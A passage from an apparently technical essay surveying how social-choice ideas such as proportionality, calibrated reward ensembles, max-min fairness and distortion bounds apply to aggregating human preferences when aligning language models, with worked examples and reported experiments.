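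The proof also assumes that people always choose the response they rank higher. In the noisy version of the running example with β = 5, the 51 people who prefer A like B nearly as much, and A wins only 32% of comparisons with B. A's cap therefore falls below its true first-choice share of 51%. The policy returns A 32% of the time, at a level of 0.62, although the caps appear to guarantee 0.99. The proportionality guarantee no longer holds, though the noise arguably improves the outcome because B has a much higher average utility.

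### Moving towards the Condorcet winner

A developer may want some proportionality without ignoring majorities. Kim and colleagues therefore add a sharpness parameter, written s here:

π(y) is proportional to u(y) · exp(s · u(y)).

At s = 0 this is the original policy. As s grows, all the probability moves to the response with the highest cap. A Condorcet winner has a cap above ½, and all its rivals have caps below ½, so in the limit the rule is Condorcet consistent.

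When a vote is close, the policy gives the winner a high probability only if s is very large. In the running example, A's probability is 51% at s = 0, 56% at s = 10 and 88% at s = 100. At s = 100, B has only 12%, and the level of proportional alignment has fallen to 0.23.

### What happened in training

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons, computed the policies and measured how often a random person would prefer the policy's choice to a film picked at random. RLHF won 77.8% of the time and Nash learning 77.1%, both with α = 0. The proportional policy won 59.9% of the time with α = 0.49, and raising s moved it gradually to 77.8% and α = 0. The average cap was 0.189, so the caps for the 20 films add up to about 3.8 and guarantee an α of about 0.26. The proportional policy's α was higher than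 that because the actual population wasn't the worst one the data allowed.

A group that misreported its rankings raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. With s = 1, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, in two phases. The model first learns to find, for each response, the rival that beats it most often, which gives an estimate of the cap. It then learns to produce responses with the probabilities that the caps imply. Training takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO, the baseline.

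The prompts in one task were ten wordings of a question about favourite colour, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated evaluators. The other tasks used 52,000 general instructions and two simulated groups, which made up 80% and 20% of the population. In the expertise task, the larger group wanted answers a primary-school pupil could follow, and the smaller group wanted answers for PhD students. In the style task, the larger group wanted friendly answers and the smaller group wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4.1 wrote an answer for each group and later classified the trained model's answers.

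| Task | Measure | s = 0 | s = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate against the original model | 62% | 84% | 86% |
| | Level α | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| | Level α | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| | Level α | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The colour task shows the expected trade-off, but its highest level is surprisingly low. With ten responses, the exact policy guarantees at least 0.2, and even choosing at random guarantees 0.1. With two groups that each want a different answer, the exact policy would reach 1. If the smaller group is the one that falls short, the trained model wrote for PhD students about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Its lead over DPO on that task is tiny. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak trade-off on the instruction tasks to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications, and describe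 the experiments as initial evidence that the method scales. The aggregation rule meets its theoretical guarantees when its probabilities are computed directly, but training a language model to follow it remains largely unsolved.

### Several rewards instead of one

Another approach, proposed in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), is to train several reward models and give each one a weight, instead of compressing disagreement into a single score. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that favour one of them equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the running example, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it gives weight 0.51 to a reward that ranks A over B over C and weight 0.49 to one that ranks B over C over A. A developer can train one policy on each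 reward and pick a policy at random for every conversation, which reproduces random dictatorship in this example. The paper also suggests showing the user an answer from every policy, merging those answers, or selecting the policy that suits the user.

Small ensembles are enough for approximate calibration. Suppose an ensemble gives equal weight to the rewards of k randomly chosen annotators. If a share p of all annotators prefers y to z, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of annotators does at least as well as the average, so there is an ensemble of 25 rewards with a root-mean-square error across pairs of at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the pairwise shares are known exactly.

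Calibration doesn't guarantee proportionality, because populations with different first choices can produce the same pairwise data. An ensemble built from the two-camp population above is also perfectly calibrated to the three-camp population. It never returns Y, which a third of the three-camp population ranks first, so its level for that population is 0, compared with 0.75 for Kim and colleagues' policy. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that learning how many people would rank each response first requires rankings or choices from larger sets, not just pairwise data.

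In practice, the method adds rewards one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the existing ensemble still makes. It was tested on four datasets with several judgements per comparison, using rewards fine-tuned from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On new prompts, two to four rewards were often enough to achieve a lower squared error than any single reward that names a winner on every pair could. That benchmark is easy to beat when people disagree a lot. If the majority on a pair is smaller than 75%, predicting an even split has a lower squared error than naming the winner, and in one of the datasets the average majority was 63%.

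Halpern and colleagues also worry that an ensemble could include a reward for views almost everyone rejects. They prove that a developer can remove rewards that contradict the population much more often than the best single reward does. The loss of calibration is small only if the cutoff for removal is a large multiple of the best reward's disagreement rate, so the theorem is useful mainly where annotators mostly agree. It is also poorly suited to protecting minorities, since the developer could remove a reward that represents a small group that disagrees with the majority on most questions.

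### Using each person's own preferences

The ambiguity disappears if the system knows what each person wants. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) assume that it knows everybody's reward function, and they treat every possible policy as a candidate in an election. There are infinitely many policies, so a policy's rank for a given person is the fraction of all policies, measured by volume, that the person likes less. Doubling somebody's rewards leaves these ranks unchanged.

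One of their rules, the proportional veto core, does produce proportional outcomes. It lets any group with a share s of the people veto a share s of the policies. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer response A and 49 prefer B, and these are the only responses, so a policy is a probability of returning A. The 49 can veto the policies that return A more than 51% of the time, and the 51 can veto those that return it less than 51% of the time. This leaves only the policy that returns A exactly 51% of the time, which is the policy of random dictatorship.

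Alamdari and colleagues found another rule, max-quantile fairness, more appealing in their experiments. It chooses the policy whose lowest rank from any person is as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that everybody ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. In a simulation where ten people cared about different warehouses and an inspector could visit only one at a time, this rule gave a Gini index of inequality of 0.06, against 0.20 for maximising total reward. But the rule doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. With only two options, A and B, it returns each half the time, even if 99 people prefer A and one prefers B.

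A system that can show several answers at once doesn't need a lottery. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), a language model summarises the opinions of n people in k statements. The goal is balanced justified representation, an adaptation of the committee axioms. It requires assigning about n/k people to each statement so that no group of at least n/k people is neglected. A group is neglected if some possible statement would be worth at least some value θ to every member, while each member's assigned statement is worth less than θ to that member.

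The process chooses the statement that n/k of the remaining people like best, judged by the least satisfied of them. It assigns those people to the statement and repeats with everyone else. Suppose this neglected a group of n/k people, meaning that they all valued some statement at θ or more but were each assigned one they valued at less than θ. Just before the process assigned the first member of the group, the whole group was unassigned, so a statement worth at least θ to n/k people was available. The statement it chose must therefore have been worth at least θ to everyone assigned to it, including that first member, which contradicts the assumption that the group was neglected.

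The proof assumes that the language model writes the best possible statement and predicts perfectly how much each person likes it. Fish and colleagues tested the result on abortion policy. They condensed the free-text opinions of 100 US residents into five statements, then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

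*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. It also limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the paper's axiom gives nine tenths of the space to the nine. Both systems start from text that each participant wrote, so they keep the link between each person and their opinions, which is lost when comparisons are pooled.

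### Why helping the worst-off group isn't proportional

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a reward for each group and trains the policy to maximize the lowest group's average reward. In the running example, if the 51 value only A and the 49 value only B, the best policy returns A half the time and B half the time. It would do the same for groups of 99 and 1. One person with unusual tastes can therefore get half the probability if the developer treats that person as a group, and two people with the same tastes can't get any more. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the equal weighting of parties as a modelling and normative choice.

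The objective also allows compromise, which first-choice proportionality doesn't. If B is worth 0.9 to the 51, the policy returns B 91% of the time and both groups get an average of about 0.91. *MaxMin-RLHF* tested a similarly easy case, in which one preference was for positive sentiment and the other for short answers. The trained model satisfied both, but this is little evidence of how it would handle groups whose wishes conflict.

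### When should a model give a minority's answer?

Suppose 10% of evaluators prefer an answer that states the wrong dose of a drug. At level 1, the model has to give that answer in a tenth of conversations, and Pareto efficiency doesn't rule the answer out, because they rank it first. Proportionality is the wrong aim here because the evaluators disagree about a fact, and some of them are mistaken.

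Halpern and colleagues also make an exception for highly contested or sensitive questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They see random sampling as most valuable in creative work and recommendations, within safety constraints. A developer could follow this advice by first removing false and dangerous answers, then dividing the probability among the rest. This largely meets the objection, but somebody still has to decide which disagreements are matters of taste, and a minority could lose more at that stage than it gains from proportional sampling.

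Counting only first choices is a more basic limitation. In the earlier profile, a hundred people have different favourites but share a second choice, which is a natural compromise. Kim and colleagues' policy returns that compromise about half the time, but only because the pairwise shares are consistent with 99 people ranking it first. If the developer learned everyone's real first choice and aimed for level 1, the policy would never return the compromise, and nearly everyone would be worse off. Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

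Even for matters of taste, sampling doesn't give more users what they want. If users have the same preferences as the evaluators in the running example, random dictatorship gives a user their favourite response 50% of the time (0.51² + 0.49²), compared with 51% for always returning A. Sampling does change who benefits. A's supporters get their favourite in 51% of conversations and B's supporters in 49%, whereas always returning A gives them 100% and 0%. To give both groups their favourite more often, the policy would have to know which group a user belongs to.

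## Can welfare and fairness to groups be guaranteed together?

A policy that can't tell users apart has to disappoint somebody whenever groups want different responses, and average utility doesn't show who. Suppose the 51 evaluators in the running example value A at 1 and the other responses at 0, while the other 49 value only B. Always returning A then gives an average utility of 0.51, the highest any lottery can reach, so its distortion is exactly 1, but the 49 get nothing. Better data on utilities wouldn't help, because always returning A is what maximizes the average.

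In a milder example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average utility, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's utilities.

### Proportional fairness from rankings

When utilities are known, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare gives every group a fair share, as the section on minorities showed. Ebadian and colleagues ask how close a rule can get if it has only rankings. They measure a lottery p by

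the maximum over alternatives a of the average over people of uᵢ(a)/uᵢ(p).

The lottery with the highest Nash welfare scores 1, the lowest possible value. The proportional-fairness distortion of p is its largest score over all non-negative utilities that fit the rankings. If it is α, two things follow:

- The group fair share holds up to a factor of α: in any group with a share s of the population, and for any other lottery q, at least one member gets at least s/α times their utility from q.
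- The geometric mean of everyone's utilities is at least 1/α of the best achievable, because a geometric mean of ratios can't exceed their average.

Like Nash welfare itself, neither guarantee needs a common scale.

A person's utility from p is at least uᵢ(a) times the probability that p returns a or something they rank above it. It equals this bound if they value a and everything they rank above it equally, and the rest at zero. The largest possible ratio of uᵢ(a) to their utility from p is therefore 1 divided by that probability. In the running example, a lottery that returns A with probability q and B otherwise has a worst-case score of 0.51/q + 0.49 against A, and 0.51 + 0.49/(1 − q) against B.

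| Output | Utilitarian distortion, unit-range | Proportional-fairness distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.96 | infinite |
| B | 1.04 | infinite |
| 7.4% A, 92.6% B (best for average utility) | 1.04 | 7.4 |
| 25.5% A, 74.5% B | 1.14 | 2.5 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.33 | 1.51 |
| 50.5% A, 49.5% B (best for fairness) | 1.33 | 1.50 |

Returning B is nearly optimal for average utility, but if the 51 value only A, they get nothing. The rule in the fourth row returns B half the time and otherwise draws a ballot.

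A rule with low utilitarian distortion can always be combined with a rule with low proportional-fairness distortion by using each rule's lottery with probability 1/2. Everybody then gets at least half the utility that either lottery would give them, so each rule's guarantee gets worse by at most a factor of 2.

Ebadian and colleagues prove that some rule keeps proportional-fairness distortion to order log m for m alternatives, and that no rule can do better than that order. The upper bound has a short proof:

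1. Imagine an opponent who draws the alternative a from a lottery y, trying to make the average ratio large. By the minimax theorem, one lottery works against every opponent if each opponent has some lottery that works against it.
2. Against y, choose from y half of the time and uniformly at random otherwise. Go down one person's ranking, and let Y be the total probability that y gives to the alternatives from the top down to a. The mixture gives those alternatives at least (Y + 1/m)/2.
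3. That person's expected ratio is therefore at most the sum of 2y(a)/(Y + 1/m) over all alternatives. This sum is below the area under the curve 2/(t + 1/m) from t = 0 to t = 1, which is 2 log(m + 1).

For a hundred alternatives, the bound is about 9.2. Mixing this rule with the stable lottery rule from the section on average utility gives a proportional-fairness distortion of at most 4 log(m + 1) and a utilitarian distortion of at most 4√m. With a hundred alternatives, these bounds are about 18 and 40, so one rule can provide both guarantees, but they are weak.

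Random dictatorship can do badly when people share a second choice, even though it looks nearly perfect in the table. In the profile where a hundred people have different favourites and rank the same compromise second, its proportional-fairness distortion is 100. Choosing the compromise half the time and using random dictatorship otherwise reduces the distortion to below 4.

The order log m bound also assumes that voters report their rankings honestly. Ebadian and colleagues show that any strategyproof rule, meaning one under which no voter can gain by misreporting, has proportional-fairness distortion of at least order √m. The harmonic rule is strategyproof and comes within a logarithmic factor of that lower bound.

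### Who bears the cost in the metric model?

In the metric model too, a group's loss can be larger than the average shows. Suppose A and B are two units apart, with the 51 voters halfway between them and the 49 one unit beyond B. If A wins, the 51 are one unit from the winner and the 49 are three units away, for a total distance of 198. If B wins, everyone is one unit away, for a total of 100. Choosing A makes the total distance 1.98 times the minimum, but the 49 are three times as far from A as from B.

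Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017) introduced the fairness ratio. For each number k, divide the total cost of the k worst-off people under the rule's output by the smallest total that any alternative could achieve for its own k worst-off people. The fairness ratio is the largest of these quotients. The case k = 1 considers only the worst-off person, and k = n considers everyone, which gives ordinary metric distortion. They proved that the fairness ratio is at most 5 for Copeland and at most 3 for random dictatorship, the same bounds as for average cost.

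The earlier proof for Plurality Veto extends in the same way. It pairs each person i with a person j, using each j only once, so that d(i, W) ≤ d(i, Y) + 2 · d(j, Y), where W is the winner and Y is any alternative. When this is summed over the k people with the highest costs under W, the first terms on the right total at most the cost of the k worst-off people under Y, and the second terms total at most twice that. The fairness ratio is therefore at most 3.

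In the metric model, a constant that bounds the average cost can also bound the cost to the worst-off. This guarantee depends mainly on the triangle inequality and fails where the inequality does, as with the drug warning that matters to only a few readers. The fairness ratio also compares losses across different people. Returning A hurts the 49 and returning B hurts the 51, and either is acceptable under the fairness ratio as long as the losses are of similar size, so the ratio doesn't guarantee the 49 a share of the outcome.

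A committee can represent groups in proportion to their size. *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection* (Kalayci, Kempe and Kher, 2024) sets a condition for committees of k members. For every group that makes up a share θ of the voters, the group's average distance to its best θk committee members must be at most γ times its average distance to the best θk candidates in the whole field. The group can be the entire electorate, so the same condition covers both group representation and the total distance between voters and the committee.

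No constant γ works for every election if groups receive their full entitlement. Kalayci, Kempe and Kher therefore calculate entitlements as though the committee had only k/α seats, for some α above 1. The Expanding Approvals Rule gives voters equal budgets that they can pool, and gradually extends each voter's approvals down their ranking. With the reduced entitlements, it achieves γ ≤ 1 + 6.71 · α/(α − 1). If α = 2, a fifth of the voters in an election for ten seats are entitled to one seat instead of two, and their average distance is at most about 14 times the best possible. The bound is loose, but the rule requires only rankings, and the guarantee covers every group without needing a list of groups.

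### What representation costs in approvals

The welfare lost by guaranteeing representation is easier to see with approval ballots. Suppose 100 voters elect 25 candidates, so the quota is 4 voters. Twenty voters approve the same 25 candidates. The other eighty form twenty groups of four, and each group approves one candidate of its own.

| Rule | Seats for the twenty | Seats for the small groups | Total approvals | Voters with a representative |
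|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 25 | 0 | 500 | 20 |
| Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) | 5 | 20 | 180 | 100 |

Justified representation is enough to require the second outcome, because each small group meets the quota. Any rule that satisfies justified representation therefore gives up 64% of the approvals in this example.

*Utilitarian Welfare and Representation Guarantees of Approval-Based Multiwinner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) measures this trade-off for many rules. It compares a committee's total approvals, and the number of voters with at least one representative, with the maximum possible for each. With k seats, approval voting always achieves the maximum approvals but may represent only 1/k of the maximum number of voters. PAV guarantees representation for at least half of the maximum number of voters, and at least 1/(2 + √k) of the maximum approvals. For 25 seats,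 the approval guarantee is one seventh of the maximum, and the example shows that the true worst case is no better than 36%.

This may not be a real loss of welfare, because counting approvals assumes that the twenty voters gain as much from their 25th representative as from their first. If their gains shrink quickly with each added representative, approval voting may be the worse rule for welfare too.

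### What can one or two comparisons per person reveal?

All these rules start from complete rankings or approval ballots, but preference datasets often contain only one comparison per person. That is too little for almost any goal other than average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison each, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because half of the answers favour each response in both cases.

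A second, independent answer from each person would distinguish people with strong preferences from indifferent people. With β = 5, people with a utility difference of 1 between the two options would repeat their first answer 98.7% of the time, while indifferent people would do so only half of the time.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies what pairwise comparisons identify when each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and every weight vector has length 1. One comparison per person is enough to identify the population's mean weights, and therefore the response with the highest average utility. If the pairs cover all directions in the feature space evenly, for example, the average difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses is proportional to the mean weights.

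This is consistent with the lower bound for one comparison per person in the section on RLHF and Nash learning. That bound requires a few people with strong preferences and many with weak ones, but here everyone's weights have length 1, so everyone's preferences have the same overall intensity.

Fairness requires knowing more than the mean preference weights. Suppose responses differ in length and formality. In one population, half the people want longer responses, half want shorter ones, and nobody cares about formality. In a second population, half want formal responses, half want casual ones, and nobody cares about length. The mean weights are zero in both, and every pair of responses splits each population evenly. Yet a planner who wants to avoid large losses should choose medium length for the first population and medium formality for the second.

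A second comparison from each person reveals the difference, because anyone in the first population who picks the longer response once will do so again. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights in this model, and that the data needed to estimate any moment of that distribution grow only polynomially with the number of features and the desired precision. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result when people pick the best of three responses.

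These results assume a particular form of utility and require a record of which answers came from the same person. They identify how many people have each kind of preference, but not what the person using the model wants.

### Limits on harm across many prompts

Suppose a developer does know each person's preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate what each participant gains or loses from a deployed model. They again assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. Each decision is a choice between two options, and a person's welfare is the utility they gain compared with deciding by coin toss.

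The model's impact is a list with one number per feature. Each number is the difference between the two options on that feature, multiplied by the model's probability of choosing the first option minus ½, and averaged over the decisions the model will face. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

The achievable impacts form a convex set, and each person's welfare is a linear function of the impact. Guaranteeing a person or group a minimum level of welfare therefore adds a linear constraint, and maximising average welfare under such constraints is a standard optimisation problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to derive a family of alignment methods that bound the harm to individuals or groups. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case.

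Whether a group counts as harmed can depend on whether welfare is counted across decisions or for each one separately. Suppose the 51 and the 49 disagree on two equally common questions. On the first, each side values its own answer 1 more than the other side's. On the second, the difference is 0.2 for the 51 and 1 for the 49. Maximising average welfare means siding with the 51 on the first question and with the 49 on the second. Compared with coin tosses, the 51 gain an average of 0.2 per question and the 49 break even. This satisfies a rule that nobody may do worse overall than with coin tosses, although the 49 lose on the first question. If the first question were the only one, the same rule would require a coin toss.

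The tests in the earlier sections apply to one prompt at a time, so under them the first question would be a loss for the 49 with nothing to offset it. Adding up gains and losses across questions seems closer to how people experience a model they use every day, but it requires forecasting which questions will come up and measuring everyone's utilities on a common scale.

### One guarantee for every listed group

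Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, need much less information. Each user gives one comparison, and the developer knows which groups the user belongs to, for example from account settings. The policy may return different responses to members of different groups. A group's distortion is

(average utility of the best single lottery for that group) / (average utility the group gets from the policy).

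Only lotteries within the allowed divergence from the reference policy can count as the best lottery. Distortion can fall below 1 because the policy may give different lotteries to different members of a group. In the running example, giving A to the 51 and B to the 49 doubles the population's average utility if each group values only its favourite.

If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately on each. But a user may belong to several groups, such as people over 45, parents and beginners, and can receive only one response. Training separately on every combination of memberships could mean 1,024 training problems for ten groups, many with hardly any data.

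Brodkey and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). It keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, the algorithm forms the current policy as a weighted mixture of the lotteries for that user's groups. The user compares two responses, and the algorithm scores the result against the current policy.

Suppose there are only two responses, the policy returns A with probability 60% and B with 40%, and the user picks B. Then B scores +0.6 and A scores −0.4, so that the policy's own average score is zero. Two updates follow for each group the user belongs to:

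- The inner update changes the group's lottery. It raises B's probability and lowers A's, then moves the lottery back within the divergence limit if necessary.
- The outer update changes the group's weight. A lottery that returned B 90% of the time would have scored 0.9 · 0.6 − 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.5, better than the policy, so its weight rises. A lottery with a negative score loses weight.

The steps get smaller as a group's scores accumulate, and the final policy is the average of all the saved policies. The inner updates ensure that no fixed lottery does much better within a group than the group's own lottery, and the outer updates ensure that the group's own lottery doesn't do much better than the policy. So no allowed lottery beats the policy by more than a small margin ε in any listed group.

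The lemma behind the Nash learning bound then applies inside each group. With g = β/4 and h = σ(β) − ½ as before,

(group's average utility) ≥ (h/g) · (its best average utility) − ε/(2g).

As the data grow, ε approaches zero, and every listed group has the distortion factor that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole (2.53 at β = 5). No algorithm that uses one comparison per person can improve on this if group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

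Distortion can be much lower when the groups are informative. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the divergence limit allows the policy to return it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. If the 51 and the 49 were the two listed groups and there were no divergence limit, the policy would learn to return A to the 51 and B to the 49.

The guarantee for finite data is much weaker. For a group that supplies N comparisons on average,

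ε = 8√(RH/N) + 8RH/N.

R is m − 1 if the current policy helps choose the pairs, and m(m − 1)/2 if the pairs are uniformly random. H is the divergence limit plus terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups and extremely slowly with the total number of comparisons. With six groups, four responses, a divergence limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, reducing ε to 0.1 takes nearly 200,000 comparisons from a group that makes up a seventh of the users. These constants are probably pessimistic, but with them the theorem requires far more comparisons than the accompanying experiments use.

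Limiting distortion for each listed group doesn't automatically limit it to the same level for the whole population. Suppose there are three equally common types of user, and everybody values A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second types, and the other contains the second and third. A policy that returns A only to the second type has a distortion of 2 for each group but 3 for the population, because the well-served users count in both groups. Adding the whole population as another group fixes this.

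### The coffee and sky experiments

The first experiment used a public tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues converted the ratings into utilities and set aside a tenth of the respondents to help choose groups, leaving 3,369 respondents. The six groups were everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or lower, parents, and people who work mainly from home. Each respondent in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, and the researchers used other respondents' ratings to measure the policy's welfare.

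In the second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong. Combining the ratings gave 1,497 artificial respondents.

The table shows the distortion of the worst-off group, averaged over runs.

| Policy | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
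| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Untrained uniform lottery | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffee drinkers as a whole, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.005, almost as good as the best single lottery. That average doesn't show that the distortion for the worst group was 1.28. That group did worse under Nash learning than when coffees were served at random. When Nash learning could move further from the uniform lottery, the population as a whole did better, but older people, women and less expert drinkers did worse. A uniform lottery was a poor choice for the sky question, though, partly because it gave one of the wrong answers a third of the time.

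These comparisons assume exact choices, for which the theoretical bound is infinite. The results were similar with β = 4, at 1.09 against 1.27 for Nash learning on coffee and 1.06 against 1.32 on the sky answers. When choices were very noisy (β of 1 or less), the version of GLHF that compares random pairs did slightly worse than the uniform lottery on coffee.

The experiments are exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues had looked at the coffee data before fixing the groups, and they deliberately included groups whose preferences ran against those of the population, for which a single policy does worst. GLHF also used each user's group memberships, which the other methods didn't have. The gap therefore measures the value of that information, and provides little evidence about whether GLHF uses it better than another group-aware method would. The experiments also used only four coffees and six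 fixed answers, a much narrower range than the responses a language model can produce.

### Why this isn't proportional representation

The groupwise guarantee doesn't depend on a group's size. A group with 1% of the users gets the same factor as one with 99%, although the smaller the group, the more users are needed overall to get enough data from it. This is possible because each user receives their own response, so the groups don't compete for a shared outcome.

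If everybody must receive the same lottery, the groups compete. Suppose two groups each value only their own favourite. The larger of their two distortions is smallest when the lottery picks each favourite half of the time, whatever the groups' sizes, as under *MaxMin-RLHF*. For groups of 99 and 1, random dictatorship would pick the single person's favourite 1% of the time, which is proportional but gives that person a distortion of 100. When the outcome is shared, giving every group equal distortion is therefore a different goal from giving each group's favourite a probability in proportion to the group's size.

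Under GLHF, a developer also has to name the groups before training and recognise their members afterwards. A minority missing from the list has no guarantee of its own. Justified representation and the core protect any large enough group whose members agree enough, even if nobody listed it.

The guarantee also does not constrain how utility is divided within a listed group. If women are a listed group and 51% of them value only A while 49% value only B, always returning A to women gives the group a distortion of 1. The 49% get nothing, just as the 49 evaluators did, unless another listed group separates them from the 51%.

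## How large are the losses on typical and real preferences?

Ebadian and colleagues note that the worst-case limits of distortion are now fairly well understood. But these limits describe the least favourable utilities that fit the data, and a rule that performs well on those may do worse than its rivals on others. To find out how much a rule usually loses, researchers have to assume how utilities are distributed or measure them.

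### Random utilities

Suppose each person's utility for each of m alternatives is an independent draw from the same distribution. The alternative in position k of a person's ranking then has an expected utility equal to the expected value of the k-th largest of m draws. Adding these values over all the ballots gives each alternative's expected total utility, so the rule with the highest expected welfare is a scoring rule, which gives alternatives points for their position on each ballot. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* proves this for every distribution that treats the alternatives alike. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected values are equally spaced, so the best rule is Borda.

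In the running example, a voter's first, second and third choices have expected values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. B then averages 0.62, A 0.505 and C 0.37, so a rule that picks A loses about 19% of the achievable utility. B would still have the highest average under most other distributions, because A has a higher average than B only if second choices are worth hardly more than last ones.

The distribution matters more when there are more alternatives. Binomial voting is the best scoring rule when each person values each alternative at 1 or 0 with equal probability. With three alternatives, it is the same as Borda. With ten, first place scores only slightly more than second (0.999 against 0.989), but fifth place scores 0.25 more than sixth, so the rule favors alternatives that many people rank in their top half.

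An average also depends on whether one divides the rule's welfare by the best achievable welfare or the reverse, which gives the distortion. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) averages the first ratio and points out that averaging the second can favour a different rule. Suppose one rule always delivers half of the best welfare, and another delivers all of it nine times out of ten and a twentieth of it otherwise. The second rule has the better average share of the best welfare (0.905 against 0.5) but the worse average distortion (2.9 against 2).

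Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, define average distortion as the expected welfare of the best alternative divided by the expected welfare of the rule's choice. Every voting rule has average distortion of order m, the number of alternatives, under the distribution of voters' values least favourable to it. By this measure, no rule is much better than picking an alternative without looking at the votes.

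Their proof uses n people who value each of m alternatives at 1 with probability 1/(nm) and otherwise at 0, so on average there is only one case of a person valuing an alternative. That person ranks the valuable alternative first, but everyone else is indifferent and ranks at random, which makes the one informative ballot hard to distinguish from the rest. Asking each person how much they value one alternative helps a great deal. For utilities of 0 and 1, Caragiannis and Fehrs give a method that asks one such question per person and keeps average distortion below a constant.

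Ordinary distributions have the opposite problem, because they can make the losses look too small. If utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, even a choice that ignores everyone's preferences has an average distortion of at most 2, because its average utility is ½ and no alternative can average more than 1. With a hundred people and ten alternatives, the best alternative averages only about 0.54, so such a choice has a distortion of about 1.09. Independent draws make all the alternatives nearly equally good in a large population. This describes a language model's responses poorly, because some are better than others for almost everybody, so I wouldn't be reassured by these small losses.

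### Noisy votes in the metric model

In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Goyal and Sarmasarkar still take the worst case over people's positions but let their rankings be random. In their main model, Plackett-Luce, each alternative has a strength of 1/d^θ for a person at distance d. The person draws a first choice with probability proportional to strength, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. A larger θ makes people more likely to rank closer alternatives higher. At θ = 2, someone twice as far from Y as from X ranks X above Y 80% of the time.

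If utility is minus the logarithm of distance, this is a Bradley-Terry model with β = θ for any one pair. Only the ratio of the distances matters, so doubling all of them doesn't change the probability of anyone's vote.

| Rule | Metric distortion, exact rankings | Metric distortion, θ = 2, many voters |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | bounded by a constant |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order m^(1/3) |
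| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | at least 1.21m − 1 |

When rankings are noisy, Copeland and Borda do better than random dictatorship and Plurality Veto, which looked best under exact rankings. Suppose there are 101 alternatives, and everybody is 0.1 units from the best one and 1 unit from each of the others. Each person ranks the best alternative above any one rival 99% of the time. But each rival is about a hundredth as likely as the best alternative to come first on a ballot, and there are a hundred rivals, so the best alternative comes first on only half of the ballots. Random dictatorship therefore picks a rival half the time, and the expected distance to its winner is 5.5 times the minimum. Copeland and Borda pick the best alternative because they use all the pairwise comparisons, and it wins each of its own almost unanimously.

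The order of the rules still depends on how noisy people's rankings are. Borda's distortion stays constant only for θ up to 2, and at θ = 4 it grows like √m. As θ increases, the results approach those for exact rankings. Goyal and Sarmasarkar argue that their figures match the usual opinion of these rules better than the classical figures do. I agree, and the result for random dictatorship seems the most relevant to language models, because one careless evaluator might pick any of a great many mediocre responses.

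### Jokes, sushi and T-shirts

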